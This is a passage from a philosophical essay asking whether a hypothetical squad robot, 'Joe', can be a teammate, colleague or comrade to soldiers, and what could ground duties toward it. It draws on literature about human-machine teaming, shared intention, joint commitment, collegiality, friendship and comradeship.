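These definitions don't specify how well a machine must play its part. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, begin with what people need in order to act together. They must be able to predict and redirect one another and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share. At an Army exercise, for instance, a brigade commander phoned one of his staff to check that he had noticed a change on the shared display, which didn't indicate who had seen it.

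People who act together also need what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, an agreement to work together that usually goes unspoken. Those who enter it put the group's goals ahead of their own short-term ones, and warn the others before dropping out. From these requirements come ten challenges for a machine, and Joe does better on some than on others:

1. **Enter into a Basic Compact.** The machine must accept the team's goals and signal when it is unable or unwilling to take part. Joe can report that it is damaged. It can never be unwilling, so it is unclear whether it accepts anything.
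2. **Model what the others are doing and intend.** Joe knows the squad's tactics, and its link to the uniform sensors may show that a soldier is in trouble before anyone else notices.
3. **Be predictable, and predict the others.** Joe won't panic or run, but soldiers may struggle to guess how it will interpret an unusual scene.
4. **Take direction.** Joe follows orders. Direction has to go both ways, though, so soldiers must also react when Joe shouts a warning.
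5. **Make its condition and intentions obvious.** Joe can talk, but Maurer doesn't say whether it announces what it is about to do.
6. **Read the others' signals,** including pauses and changes of pace. A robot that can hold a casual conversation can probably do this.
7. **Negotiate goals when the situation changes.** Joe could propose another way to carry out an order, but it can't hold out for a different order.
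8. **Plan in a way that others can revise.** Maurer does not describe how Joe plans.
9. **Draw attention to what matters without flooding people with detail.** Joe records everything, so it would need good judgment about what to leave out.
10. **Keep the effort of coordination low.** Joe should adapt to the soldiers, and a robot that needed a long briefing before every move would fail here.

Some of these demands conflict. A machine that adapts to its users becomes harder for them to predict, and one that handles problems on its own may also hide them. Klein and colleagues describe autopilots that compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing, until the system reaches its limit and the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Joe could similarly compensate for a failing knee joint, walking normally until the joint collapsed in a doorway. A simple alarm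 doesn't solve this, because a fixed threshold usually triggers it too early or too late.

In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They expected that machines might eventually join teams as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Maurer's Joe has most of the skills that those machines lacked. The remaining doubt is whether Joe can "accept" a goal. Joe can if that means working towards the goal reliably and warning of failure, but not if it means agreeing to something Joe could have refused.

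### Bratman and shared intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), and later work, explains acting together through the intentions of the individuals involved. In his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if they meet these conditions:

- Each intends that they paint the house together.
- Each intends that they do so because both of them intend it, and by means of plans that fit together. They can leave the colour open for now, but they don't share the intention if one insists on red all over and the other on blue.
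- All of this is out in the open. Each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

For full cooperation, Bratman adds that the painters must respond to each other as they work and be ready to help each other.

Joe can meet the requirement to intend if we accept Bratman's view that an intention settles what someone will do, leads them to work out the means, and rules out conflicting plans. A robot could have such a state without feeling anything. But if the squad is searching a house, Joe has to intend that the squad clear it, not only to guard the stairs during the search. Otherwise Joe will still be guarding the stairs after the others have given up, instead of noticing that the search has stopped and asking what to do next.

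To share an intention, each person must act partly because of the other's intention. Bratman imagines a mafioso who intends that the two of you go to New York together, and plans to achieve this by throwing you into the boot of his car. You don't share an intention, because his plan doesn't rely on yours. Joe doesn't treat the soldiers like this, but they may treat Joe similarly. If they rely on it only as they would on a locked door, they aren't counting on its intentions, so they share no intention with it, however well it plans. Joe's membership therefore depends partly on how the soldiers understand it, and on whether they are right to think it intends anything.

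It also has to be common knowledge that everyone intends the same thing. Joe could learn the soldiers' intentions from the briefing and from what they do. The soldiers have less evidence of Joe's intentions, since a robot might say "we're clearing the house" only because its programming produces suitable remarks. They would need experience of how Joe behaves when plans change.

Bratman's conditions may be too demanding, even for people. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has argued that large groups can act together even when some members don't care whether the project succeeds. A bored private who only does what he is told may not intend for the squad to clear the house, yet he is clearly in the squad. If playing a part in a plan that others share is enough for membership, Joe qualifies without having any intention about the group. But a tripwire flare also plays a part in the plan, and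 nobody counts it as a member, so something more must make the private one.

### Gilbert and joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks belonging to a team requires that members owe something to one another. Her example, in *Walking Together* (1990), is two people out for a walk. If one draws ahead without a word, the other may fairly complain, but a stranger who happened to be going the same way could not. Gilbert's explanation is that the two walkers have a joint commitment. Each has openly shown that he is ready to commit himself with the other, and once both have done so, neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each then owes it to the other to do his part, and may rebuke the other for failing to do his.

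Joe can go through the outward steps, such as saying "ready" when the squad leader asks, but it probably doesn't commit itself to anything by doing so. Its lack of choice doesn't by itself rule out a commitment, because Gilbert holds that even a coerced agreement can bind people. But a commitment gives a conscript a reason to stay when he wants to run, and Joe needs no such reason because it cannot desert. Its "ready" reports its condition, like a green light on a radio.

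Rebukes raise a similar problem. If Joe lets somebody come up the stairs unseen, Torres can swear at it, and if it learns from criticism, it may do better next time. But this is a rebuke in Gilbert's sense only if Joe owed Torres a proper watch. Joe can also tell Torres that he has left his post, and the reminder may be justified, because Torres owes it to the other soldiers to stay there. For the reminder to be a rebuke, Torres must also owe it to Joe to stay.

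Suppose instead that Joe could turn down a mission for reasons of its own, and sometimes did. When this Joe said it was ready, the soldiers would learn what it had decided, so it would be a much better candidate for a joint commitment. If it was a party to one, the soldiers would owe it their part in return. Gilbert's kind of membership therefore has more serious consequences than the functional kind, since having a distinct role and being useful to others doesn't by itself entitle a machine to anything.

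Bratman denies that acting together always involves such obligations. Two singers can perform a duet even if each has announced that he may stop whenever he likes. An infantry squad couldn't work on those terms, because nobody would turn his back on a doorway if the soldier guarding it had reserved the right to leave. But a soldier's obligations are useful to the squad largely because they keep him at his post when he would rather be elsewhere. Joe never wants to be elsewhere, and Joe's programming can give the squad the same reliability, so Joe could be an excellent partner without being committed to anyone.

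### Groom and Nass's doubts, and the example of dogs

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots would fail as teammates for psychological reasons. People in a team work from similar mental models, or pictures of the task and of one another. They also trust one another, which Groom and Nass thought requires both sides to understand that each will be affected if the trust breaks down. Robots have neither humanlike mental models nor a sense of self. Groom and Nass predicted that people would look for human qualities in robots anyway, find them missing, and reject the robots.

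In an earlier experiment, Nass (1996) found that people felt they were in a team with a computer when their results depended on it, but not when they merely shared an identity with it. Nass's later argument is about whether a robot can live up to that initial feeling. Joe may be especially likely to disappoint, because its jokes and conversation encourage soldiers to expect a person. It is self-aware only in a limited sense, and it has no life of its own that a breach of trust could damage.

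Carter-Browne and colleagues call part of Groom and Nass's argument circular because it treats teamwork as inherently human and then excludes machines for not being human. This objection doesn't apply to the prediction that people will reject robots, which experience could confirm or refute. Carter-Browne and colleagues also distinguish emotional trust from an estimate of a teammate's competence and reliability. A machine can make such an estimate, and it is vulnerable in the practical sense that it can't do its job if a teammate fails. This is enough to coordinate work, but it isn't what Groom and Nass had in mind, since a machine that fails because of someone else might not care that it failed.

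Defenders of robot teammates often point to dogs. In *Tools or Teammates?*, an online discussion among specialists, McCarthy (2023) gives the example of search-and-rescue dogs, which work well with people despite lacking human cognitive abilities. Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies teams, replies that it may be better to think of machine teammates as "members of another species". The example is good evidence that partners don't need humanlike minds, but it doesn't show that robots have whatever makes dogs good partners, which may include wanting to please their handlers. Groom and Nass could also argue that a dog assists a team without being a member of it. Since nobody doubts that dogs find people, that disagreement would be mostly about the word "member".

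### Shneiderman's case for powerful tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to designers trying to build "teammates." He argues that this goal leads them to copy human traits and neglect what machines do better than people, such as sensing things that humans can't and displaying large amounts of information at once. He would rather they built powerful tools that people control, so that it remains clear who is responsible. By this reasoning, an army should ask why Joe tells jokes. The squad might be safer with a machine that showed everyone a live picture of what was behind them.

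Shneiderman also doubts that machines are flexible enough for teamwork. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that a teammate needs flexibility only within its own task. They agree with him that a machine shouldn't pretend to be human, and think it should make its limits clear. In McCarthy's discussion, the engineer Michael Rayo warns that the word "tool" can mislead designers too. Once a machine draws conclusions from data, it influences what people notice and how they understand a situation, and designers who think of it as a hammer may overlook this. Rayo mentions the middle position that machines can be team players without being teammates. Another participant, Christopher Miller, argues that designers should at least allow for the teammate idea because users regularly treat machines as teammates. That is a good reason to plan for such behaviour, but it doesn't show that users are right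 to see machines this way.

The two sides would agree on much of the engineering. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) write in *How to make automated systems team players* that people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and must be able to redirect it easily. A good tool must meet both requirements too. The two sides differ mainly over initiative. A machine that waits for instructions is easier to control, but of little use when nobody can give them in time. Shneiderman's advice is therefore strongest for command posts and weakest for the kind of fighting Maurer imagined.

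### How well mixed teams perform

In 2022 Thomas O'Neill and colleagues published a review of 76 studies of teams that combined people with autonomous agents. Seventy of the studies measured performance, 39 workload, 24 trust, 23 awareness of the situation and 15 coordination. Only six measured shared mental models, although Groom and Nass's argument depends heavily on them.

Mixed teams tended to perform worse than all-human teams, according to O'Neill. They generally did better when the agents had more autonomy, when members depended more on one another, and when people and machines trained together. How well members communicated made a more consistent difference than how often. Agents were no more useful on hard tasks than on easy ones, and they too often reacted to requests instead of anticipating what others needed.

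In one line of this research, three-member teams flew simulated drone missions, with software filling one of the roles in some teams. These mixed teams varied their coordination least. All-human teams with an expert in one role performed best, and they could keep to a routine or depart from it as the situation required. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws partly on aviation research, similarly reports that mixed teams scored significantly lower on noticing and handling unexpected events together and struggled to reorganise when they met a new kind of problem.

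A machine can also coordinate well with other machines and still be a poor partner for people. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a group of five AI players that beat human champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The AI players did worse with human teammates because they had trained only with one another.

All these results come from an earlier generation of software. O'Neill also notes that the research in his review took place in laboratories, with student teams formed for the studies and little at stake. The studies didn't always establish whether participants saw the agent as a team member. The results show that mixed teams can fall short even when the task is well defined, but they don't show how a squad would perform with a machine as capable as Joe.

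Newer evidence is mixed. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites a healthcare review that found AI often improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI rarely complemented each other strongly. The benefit depended on how they worked together and on the clinician's expertise. Because the review covers clinicians, it is weak evidence about a squad that has to move through a building together.

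Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 studies published between 2015 and August 2025. Of these, 24 focused mainly on performance, 15 on trust and ten on team processes such as coordination. About an eighth concerned aviation or the military. The review mostly describes what researchers have studied. It doesn't calculate how far teams of humans and AI lag behind all-human teams, but it cites another review that found lower trust and weaker coordination in teams that included AI.

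Experiments support Klein and colleagues on predictability. Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make an AI more accurate but make the team perform worse, because users had learned when the old version made mistakes and the new one made different mistakes. Siu and colleagues found that people playing a cooperative game preferred the AI partner that was easier to coordinate with, although it did not score noticeably better. An army that improved Joe's software might therefore want the squad to practise with Joe again before the next patrol.

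### Joe on rear security

Robot dogs have already searched houses in a US Army exercise to make sure they were clear, according to a magazine report quoted in Slashdot's *Will America's Next Soldiers Be Machines?* Suppose Joe's squad is clearing a house. Torres and three others are entering the upstairs rooms one at a time, while Joe stands in the corridor facing the stairs they came up. This is rear security, the job of covering their six. The others can't watch the stairs while they're watching a doorway, so their lives depend on Joe.

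The soldiers need Joe to stay in place, tell an armed man from a frightened resident, and give warnings short enough to be useful, such as "one man on the stairs, no weapon". When they move to the next room, Joe should move with them without an order each time. Stowers and colleagues call this implicit coordination, in which each member acts on what the others are likely to do next, and they regard it as the main gap in how machines coordinate with people. Joe must also warn the soldiers if its camera fails, because relying on a guard that has stopped watching is more dangerous than having no guard.

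The soldiers should know beforehand what Joe will do if someone appears. If Torres expects Joe to shout before firing, but Joe will fire at once, Torres may step into the corridor at the wrong moment. Konaev, Huang and Chahal make the same point in *Trusted Partners* (2021) about a partly unmanned convoy, where a soldier driving one truck needs to know how the automated system will respond to an obstacle.

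A remotely operated robot, with a soldier outside the house watching through its camera, would meet many of the same needs:

| What the soldiers need | Joe | Remotely operated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something watching the stairs | Yes, without tiring | Yes, while the operator is alert and the link works |
| A short, useful warning | Yes, if it judges well what matters | Yes, from the operator |
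| A distinction between an enemy and a resident | Only if its judgment is good enough | The operator decides from the camera picture |
| Movement with the squad without constant orders | Yes, if it anticipates well | Partly, because the operator sees less and reacts with a delay |
| Notice that it can no longer do the job | Yes, if its makers provided for this | Usually, but a lost link may also cut off the warning |
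| A quick response to a change of plan | Yes | Yes, while the link works |
| A partner who has committed to them and whom they can rebuke | No | Yes, the operator |

With the remotely operated robot, the operator is the team member and the robot is his equipment. He intends for the squad to clear the house, the others know this, and they can blame him if he looks away. Joe has no operator and is better at some of the work, especially if the enemy jams the radio. But replacing the remotely operated robot with Joe removes a human member from rear security, and it is unclear whether Joe is a member of the same kind.

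Joe is a team member in the functional sense, since it has its own role, the others depend on it, and it can adjust its actions to the common goal. It may also share an intention in Bratman's sense, if its plans count as intentions and the soldiers are right to rely on them as such. It is not a party to a joint commitment, because it can't bind itself to the others and there is no good reason to think that they are bound to it. Maurer suggests that a soldier might rescue Joe because it was part of the team. But Joe was clearly part of the team only in the sense that the squad worked with it and relied on it, which is not yet a reason to run into gunfire for Joe's sake.

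## Whether a robot can be a colleague or a comrade

A squad can rely on a machine to watch the stairs without feeling any bond with it. "Colleague" and "comrade" both suggest a bond, but a colleague may be only someone you work with. A comrade is a fellow soldier who shares your danger, and you owe each other loyalty. Joe could meet the lower standard for a colleague without being a comrade.

### What makes people colleagues

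Betzler and Löschke (2021), in *Collegial Relationships*, list three things that colleagues may have in common: the kind of work they do, the organisation or purpose they work for, and their status or level of responsibility. Two people usually count as colleagues if they share at least two of these. A mathematics professor and a philosophy professor at the same university are colleagues because they have the same employer and similar duties, while a chief executive and the company's janitor are not because they share only an employer.

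Torres and Joe both guard doorways and serve the Army, so Joe seems to meet the tests of shared work and a shared organisation. It does badly on status because it has no rank and its owners can turn it off. Manjikian (2018), in *Conflict, Cohesion, and Comrades in Arms*, expects soldiers to supervise robots and perhaps to take orders from them, but neither arrangement would make a soldier and a robot equals.

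Meeting two of the three conditions would be enough if Joe were a person. But Betzler and Löschke wrote their test for people, and they think of colleagues as peers who acknowledge that they are roughly equal. An army mule also hauls the squad's loads and belongs to the Army, so it would pass almost as easily as Joe. We can use the test to work out which people are colleagues, but not whether a robot could be one.

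Betzler and Löschke's account of what colleagues do for each other is more useful here. One good that colleagues provide is solidarity. For example, when Bertha covers Albert's shift so that he can take his sick child to hospital, she treats his problem as her own. They think solidarity is valuable even when it changes nothing, as might happen if academics abroad campaigned for persecuted colleagues in Turkey.

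The other good is recognition. Betzler and Löschke argue that only people who know a job from the inside can fully appreciate how well someone else does it. For example, a journal rejects a paper by Doris, a university lecturer, after several rounds of revision. Her husband knows she is disappointed, because he loves her and she has told him, but her colleague Christine understands why, because she has probably had papers rejected too.

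A good colleague has to be good at the job, because someone who is willing to help but never able to is no help. Joe is better at much of the job than anyone else in the squad.

### Nyholm and Smids on robots as good colleagues

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2020) argue in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* that people who treat robots as valued colleagues may not be making a mistake. Most of what makes someone a good colleague is how they behave at work, and we care much less about the inner lives of our colleagues than about those of our friends and lovers. A robot that behaves well enough can therefore be a good colleague, even if it could never be a good friend.

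The ethicist Pär Segerdahl summarises their criteria on The Ethics Blog. Joe meets most of them:

| A good colleague | Joe |
|---|---|
| Works well with others towards shared goals | Yes, in the roles the squad gives it |
| Chats and helps to keep work pleasant | Yes, it jokes with each soldier |
| Treats others respectfully and does not bully | It behaves respectfully and never loses its temper |
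| Gives support when someone needs it | Yes, it carries loads, bandages wounds and translates |
| Learns and develops with the others | Only if its software learns, which Maurer doesn't specify |
| Turns up and is reliable | Yes, more than any human, until a part fails |
| Adapts to how others are doing and shares their values at work | It can detect their stress. It shares their values only in the sense that it acts on them |
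| Perhaps socialises a little | It stays with the squad at meals but can't eat |

Nyholm and Smids think many robots already meet several of these criteria and that later ones will meet more. They see socialising as harder for robots than the other criteria.

Segerdahl finds the argument realistic and a little worrying. He describes a grocery manager who advertised for staff who "like people", and who put the phrase in quotation marks himself. The manager wanted employees to smile and greet customers, and didn't care whether they meant it. Professional life often works this way, and Segerdahl fears that people will get so used to friendly behavior that they forget it differs from actually liking people.

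The main premise, that inner life matters less in a colleague, is plausible for most jobs. A man who privately dislikes you but always covers your shift when your child is ill is still a good colleague. But the premise depends on work being separate from the rest of life, and in an infantry squad it hardly is. Squad members sleep, eat and grieve within a few feet of each other for months. Nyholm and Smids's argument is therefore much stronger for a warehouse than for Joe's squad.

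### What artificial colleagues lack

In *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, Bieber and Unruh (2025) reject the conclusion for warehouses too. They distinguish three kinds of relationship between colleagues, each with its own benefits. Professional relationships provide the solidarity and recognition that Betzler and Löschke describe. In collegial friendships, an idea they take from the philosopher Mlonyeni, people support each other emotionally and appreciate each other as particular individuals, not only for the job they do. In collaborative relationships, people who carry out a plan together share the experience and the achievement.

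Bieber and Unruh argue that present and foreseeable AI systems lack three things that human colleagues have:

- **Robust autonomy.** A system chooses its means but not its final ends, and it can't decide to leave for a different career.
- **An inner life.** As far as anyone knows, it has no sensations or emotions that last over time and that it can reflect on.
- **Equal moral and political standing.** It is not a fellow citizen, and nobody treats it as one.

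The first two limit solidarity. Finding a problem hard partly means feeling frustrated by it, and people draw on such feelings to understand one another's difficulties. Solidarity also means putting your own aims aside for a while, and a system whose main aims come from its designers has few of its own to put aside. Nyholm himself later argued that robots cannot show solidarity because they lack the understanding and emotion it requires.

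A robot's ability to give recognition is limited for a similar reason. A robot may calculate from thousands of records that Torres has just run very fast for a man carrying 40 kilograms, and tell him so. Bieber and Unruh accept that this could be encouraging, and even that machines might imitate empathy convincingly, but they deny that this is recognition in the full sense. They are partly right. An athletics coach who never won a race can judge a runner's skill very well, and Joe could judge Torres's. But Joe can't recognise from experience how hard the run was for Torres, because running is no strain for a robot.

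A robot without an inner life also can't give people most of what collegial friends give each other, and it can share experiences only in a limited way, since feeling that you are in something together requires someone else who feels it too. Bieber and Unruh consider the reply that it might be enough for people to believe that the machine shares their feelings. Experiments would then have to test whether people can feel camaraderie because of that belief. Studies so far find that people consider work with other humans more meaningful and motivating.

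Shared achievement is different. If Joe and the squad bring a wounded civilian down a mountain, they have done something the soldiers might not have managed alone. Part of the value of a joint achievement lies in how hard it is to work together. A robot can make this easier, because it is more accommodating than a moody human, but also harder, because the soldiers have to learn new skills to work with it.

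Joe's lack of equal standing matters mostly for society. At work, people learn to compromise with others they didn't choose, which makes them better citizens and holds society together. Bieber and Unruh think that dealing with a robot could at best train people for such relationships, while dealing with a human colleague is already one.

Nyholm replied to this kind of criticism in a later chapter, *AI, Robot Co-workers and Humans*. He suggested that being a good colleague comes in degrees, as friendship does, so robots could be good colleagues to some degree, though "perhaps only a very limited degree". Bieber and Unruh can accept this. They argue that a selfish human colleague might improve, while a robot's limits follow from what it is. The two sides then differ little about robots and mostly about how high the standard for a "good" colleague should be.

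Bieber and Unruh also consider far more advanced systems, with real autonomy and feelings, that could make real sacrifices and care about the people they worked with. But these systems might sense radiation and be unable to taste food, or occupy several bodies at once, and their needs could be so unlike ours that we would still share few experiences with them. This seems too pessimistic about soldiers. Torres would probably not mind that a robot couldn't taste food if it could fear the same machine gun.

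Bieber and Unruh point out that AI systems can still be excellent team members. They worry more about how these systems may affect relationships between people. Workers may stop grumbling together if a system reports to management, and a system that always behaved perfectly might make ordinary colleagues seem tiresome. Joe could have both effects, because it transmits everything it hears and is never tired or irritable. Bieber and Unruh conclude that policymakers weighing AI's effects on relationships at work should give strict priority to relationships between humans. By that standard, a soldier's rapport with Joe would not make up for the loss of a human squadmate's company.

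### Danaher and friends who turn out to be actors

In 2019, the philosopher John Danaher went further than Nyholm and Smids and argued that robots could be friends in the fullest sense. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, explain that he starts from Aristotle, who distinguished friends who are useful or pleasant from friends who admire each other and wish each other well for their own sake. Writers usually say this highest kind of friendship requires mutual goodwill, authenticity, rough equality and a variety of shared activities. Several philosophers accept that a robot could be a useful or pleasant friend but think it could never be more.

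Danaher answers that we judge whether people meet these conditions by how they behave over time, because we can't look into a friend's mind to check for goodwill. If a robot behaved just as consistently, he argues, it would be unfair to ask more of it than of a human. He thinks the obstacles to such a robot are technical, so engineers might overcome them.

Bieber and Unruh object that we would be upset to discover our friends were actors who felt nothing for us. They mention *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero finds out that his whole life is a television programme. He wanted people who cared about him, even if the actors had played their parts perfectly.

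Danaher could reply that the actors' behaviour was not consistent, because they went home, dropped the pretence and talked about their contracts, whereas Joe has no home to go to. But an actor could keep up the part until he died, never slipping and never feeling anything for you. If you somehow learned this, you would still think you had lost something. His behaviour was good evidence of a friendship that did not exist.

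The complaint about unfairness also fails in Joe's case. We infer that other people have feelings partly because they are made as we are and their behaviour has similar causes. We know that designers produced Joe's friendly behaviour on purpose, and Maurer stipulates that Joe feels no suffering, fear or pride. Danaher's argument is stronger for a robot whose inner life is unknown.

Prescott and Robillard wonder whether Aristotle's standard, which demands equality, is the right one. People value their bonds with dogs, and with relatives who need constant care, although these relationships are unequal. This is a fair criticism, but it does little to show that Joe could be a colleague or comrade. Unlike Joe, a dog is glad to see you, which is why Bieber and Unruh accept that sniffer dogs can offer some emotional support.

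Sætra (2020) says in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* that robots are already our partners, but only in the sense that people treat them as partners. The soldiers may likewise come to feel that Joe is their friend, but that feeling would not show that Joe is one.

### What comradeship adds

Comrades need not be friends, so Joe might still be a comrade even though it fails as a friend. In *Under the Mountain* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Clark compares the two bonds as soldiers describe them in their memoirs. He notes that friends choose each other and that friendship is private and usually between two people, while comrades find themselves in the same barracks and share a public bond that extends to the whole group. Joe joins the group much as any replacement does, without being chosen by its members.

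The two bonds can even conflict. The American writer Tim O'Brien, whom the Army drafted in 1968, hated basic training and got through it by talking privately with a friend named Erik. To O'Brien, comradeship was part of what the Army was doing to him. George Orwell, who fought in a militia in the Spanish Civil War, remembered comradeship as strange and valuable because it gave him a taste of real equality. Clark thinks both were partly right, since a soldier gives up privacy and some independence but gains one of the great pleasures of military life.

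Clark analyses that pleasure with a phrase from J. Glenn Gray, a philosopher and veteran of the Second World War, who called comradeship a "confraternity of danger and exposure". Clark finds three elements in it. Soldiers act together under threat. Afterwards each knows what the others went through and can say he was there. They are also exposed to one another, because each sees the others up close and knows that they see him.

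The journalist Sebastian Junger spent much of 2007 and 2008 with an American platoon in Afghanistan. In *Book Excerpt* (2010), he describes an ambush in which about a dozen Taliban fighters opened fire from fifteen or twenty feet and hit every man in the lead squad within seconds. One soldier went down with eight wounds, and another, shot through the thigh and calf, fell back and returned fire. In Carnegie Council's *A Conversation with Sebastian Junger*, he says that soldiers miss the brotherhood when they come home and cannot recreate it there because the stakes are too low.

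The danger that matters to comrades is the threat of losing something, and the soldiers stand to lose their lives, their legs or each other. Joe would have stood in the same gunfire, and the bullets could have destroyed it, but if it has nothing to lose, it would not have shared that danger. We don't say that the squad's truck shares the danger, though it can be destroyed too.

The operator of a remote-controlled robot can care very much whether the soldiers get out, but nobody is shooting at him, so they might hesitate to call him a comrade in the full sense. Joe goes where the operator doesn't, but that alone doesn't mean it shares the soldiers' danger.

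Joe remembers what happened very well, probably better than anyone else, and could settle an argument about who fired first. But it did not experience the fear, so when it says "I was there," that means little more than that it recorded the events, as a camera would.

Torres is exposed to Joe, with almost no exposure in return. Joe can tell through the uniform sensors when Torres is frightened, but Torres can't discover a weakness Joe wants to hide, because Joe doesn't want to hide any. Joe also transmits what it observes. Clark describes the platoon as a pocket of equality within a hierarchy, where the men know things about each other that their superiors may not. A squadmate that reports everything to those superiors would threaten that equality.

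### Whether Joe can sacrifice anything

Suppose a grenade lands in the corridor and Joe drops onto it. Torres lives, and Joe is scrap metal. Torres is certainly better off, but that doesn't show that Joe made a sacrifice. The case against it is short:

1. To make a sacrifice is to give up something that matters to you for someone else's sake.
2. Nothing matters to Joe.
3. Therefore Joe cannot make a sacrifice.

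The same reasoning applies to small favours. If Joe takes Torres's turn on guard at three in the morning, Torres gets his sleep, but Joe gives up nothing because it doesn't sleep. If another exhausted soldier takes the turn instead, Torres also learns that someone was willing to go without sleep for him.

The second premise is open to doubt. Maurer describes Joe as having beliefs about where it would be safer, and the designers of such an expensive machine would surely give it the goal of protecting itself. When Joe covers the grenade, it acts against that goal. Bieber and Unruh would answer that Joe's goals come from its designers, but soldiers didn't choose to want to live either, so this answer is weak on its own.

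A better answer is that a sacrifice requires a loss that is bad for the one who makes it. A designer might rank Joe's goals so that protecting soldiers comes before protecting itself. If Joe is then destroyed while saving them, the outcome is bad for nobody. A soldier who falls on a grenade may also have decided that his friends come first, but he loses years with his children, and that is bad for him even if he chose rightly. Some philosophers think that a being's life can go badly only if it has experiences. Others think it is enough for the being to want something and not get it. On the second view, a robot that felt nothing could still make a sacrifice if it had strong enough wants of its own, though it would have to want things in a fuller sense than a chess program wants to win.

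When Joe is destroyed, the Army loses an expensive machine. A commander who sends Joe through the door first is giving up equipment to save people. This is a good trade, and it is the main reason an army would want a robot like Joe.

Joe could make a sacrifice if it cared about continuing to exist, had memories of the squad that no one had copied, and were free to stay behind the wall. If this Joe ran out to pull Torres back, it would be risking something of its own for him, and it would have a strong claim to be a comrade. It would be risking much less if the factory had a copy of its memory from the night before. But a Joe that could make a sacrifice would present an army with much the same paradox that Sparrow found in robots that can suffer, because the army could no longer send it in first with an easy conscience.

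### Fear of failing the others, and trust

Many soldiers say that in combat they fear letting the others down more than dying. They have good reason, because, as Clark points out, anything about a man in a platoon, even how he ties his boots or whether he drinks enough water, may decide whether everyone survives. Joe's makers left out both this fear and peer pressure. The squad may be glad they did, since fear of shame also pushes people into stupid risks.

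Joe can stay at its post without the fear, but in a soldier the fear also shows that the others matter to him. Orwell writes that when a militiaman refused an order, his leaders first appealed to him in the name of comradeship rather than punishing him at once. Nobody would need to appeal to Joe this way, and Joe would have no sense of comradeship to appeal to.

Trust between comrades is similar. Following Annette Baier, many philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on him, because only trust can be betrayed. A squadmate who knows you are counting on him betrays you if he slips away to save himself, but a parachute that fails does not. Joe can't desert or join the enemy, so Joe can't betray the soldiers. They therefore rely on Joe rather than trust him, even if they feel warmly toward him.

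People can still betray the squad through Joe. If Torres tells Joe at night that he is thinking of deserting and an officer reads the transcript the next morning, his complaint is really against whoever let him believe the conversation was private, though he may say that Joe betrayed him.

### A fearless soldier who likes nobody

These requirements may seem too strict. When someone is shooting at you from the stairs, you need the soldier behind you to shoot back, and his feelings don't help you. Junger's *Excerpt* (2010) opens with a similar remark by Lord Moran, a British doctor who served in the First World War. Moran wrote that cowardice is something a man does, and that what passes through his mind "is his own affair". If comradeship is also a matter of what someone does, then Joe is a comrade.

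Private Reed, a hypothetical human soldier, has never felt fear and has no affection for anyone in his squad. He does every task well, takes his share of the bad ones, and would go back for a wounded man because he considers it his job. The others find him cold, but most would still call him a comrade and would rather have him behind them than a devoted friend who freezes under fire. Junger's idea of brotherhood supports them. In his talk *WAR* (2011), he distinguishes brotherhood from friendship, and elsewhere he has described it as an agreement to put the group's safety above your own, however you feel about the people in it.

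Reed's case shows that neither fear nor affection is necessary, so Joe's lack of them can't count against it. But the case doesn't show that conduct is enough, because Reed has a life to lose, even though he isn't afraid of dying. He could also have stayed behind the wall, and he knows that the others are counting on him. When he goes out for a wounded man, he gives them something, even if without warmth.

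To consider conduct alone, we would have to take more away from Reed. Suppose that he also has no plans, doesn't care whether he lives, and cannot disobey an order, but still performs perfectly. The others would probably hesitate to call him a comrade and might suspect that something terrible had happened to him. O'Brien feared that basic training would change him in this way. He wrote that talking honestly with Erik was proof that the two of them were not cattle or machines.

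If Torres were the only human in a squad of eight Joes, each of them would cover him without fail, and he might well be safer than he was before. But nobody else in the squad would have been frightened during the ambush or relieved to survive it, and nobody would have risked anything for him. Despite their reliability, he would have good reason to feel that he had fought alone.

Clark observes that armies encourage comradeship largely because it is useful in combat. For many tasks, Joe is just as useful without it, and in that sense the squad needs only conduct from him. But if the emptied-out Reed lay bleeding in the street, the others would still have a reason to rescue him that didn't depend on how well he had performed or whether he was fond of them.

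## What could ground a duty to a robot squadmate

Soldiers who went back for Private Reed, even after he had stopped caring whether he lived, would be doing it for his sake. They can have a duty to him only if something about him, or about his place among them, makes it possible to wrong him. Philosophers call this the ground of his moral status, or what makes him a moral patient. Joe has some of the features that philosophers have proposed as grounds and lacks others, so whether soldiers could have such a duty to Joe depends on which proposals are right.

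### The capacity to suffer

In a footnote published in 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk. If a being can suffer, others have a reason not to cause it pain, whatever else it lacks. Joe cannot suffer, so this argument gives nobody a duty to Joe, though it doesn't rule out a duty on some other ground.

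Maurer relies on this gap in the Modern War Institute version of his essay, where he denies that a thing must be able to suffer to earn "respect, fair treatment, and decency". His logic is sound, but he is probably wrong about Bentham, who thought that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so nothing could be good or bad for a being that felt neither. Joe might still count if it felt pleasure. Maurer rules out pride, comradeship and an emotional response to music, but not every pleasure. If Joe enjoyed its own jokes, Bentham would have to take that enjoyment into account.

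Maurer's use of "earning" also mixes two kinds of respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall separated in 1977. People earn the first kind by doing something well, as a good marksman does. The second kind is taking someone's interests into account, and nobody has to earn it, since we owe it even to a newborn. Joe could earn the first kind by shooting well, but that would not show that the soldiers owe Joe the second kind, which includes decency and fair treatment.

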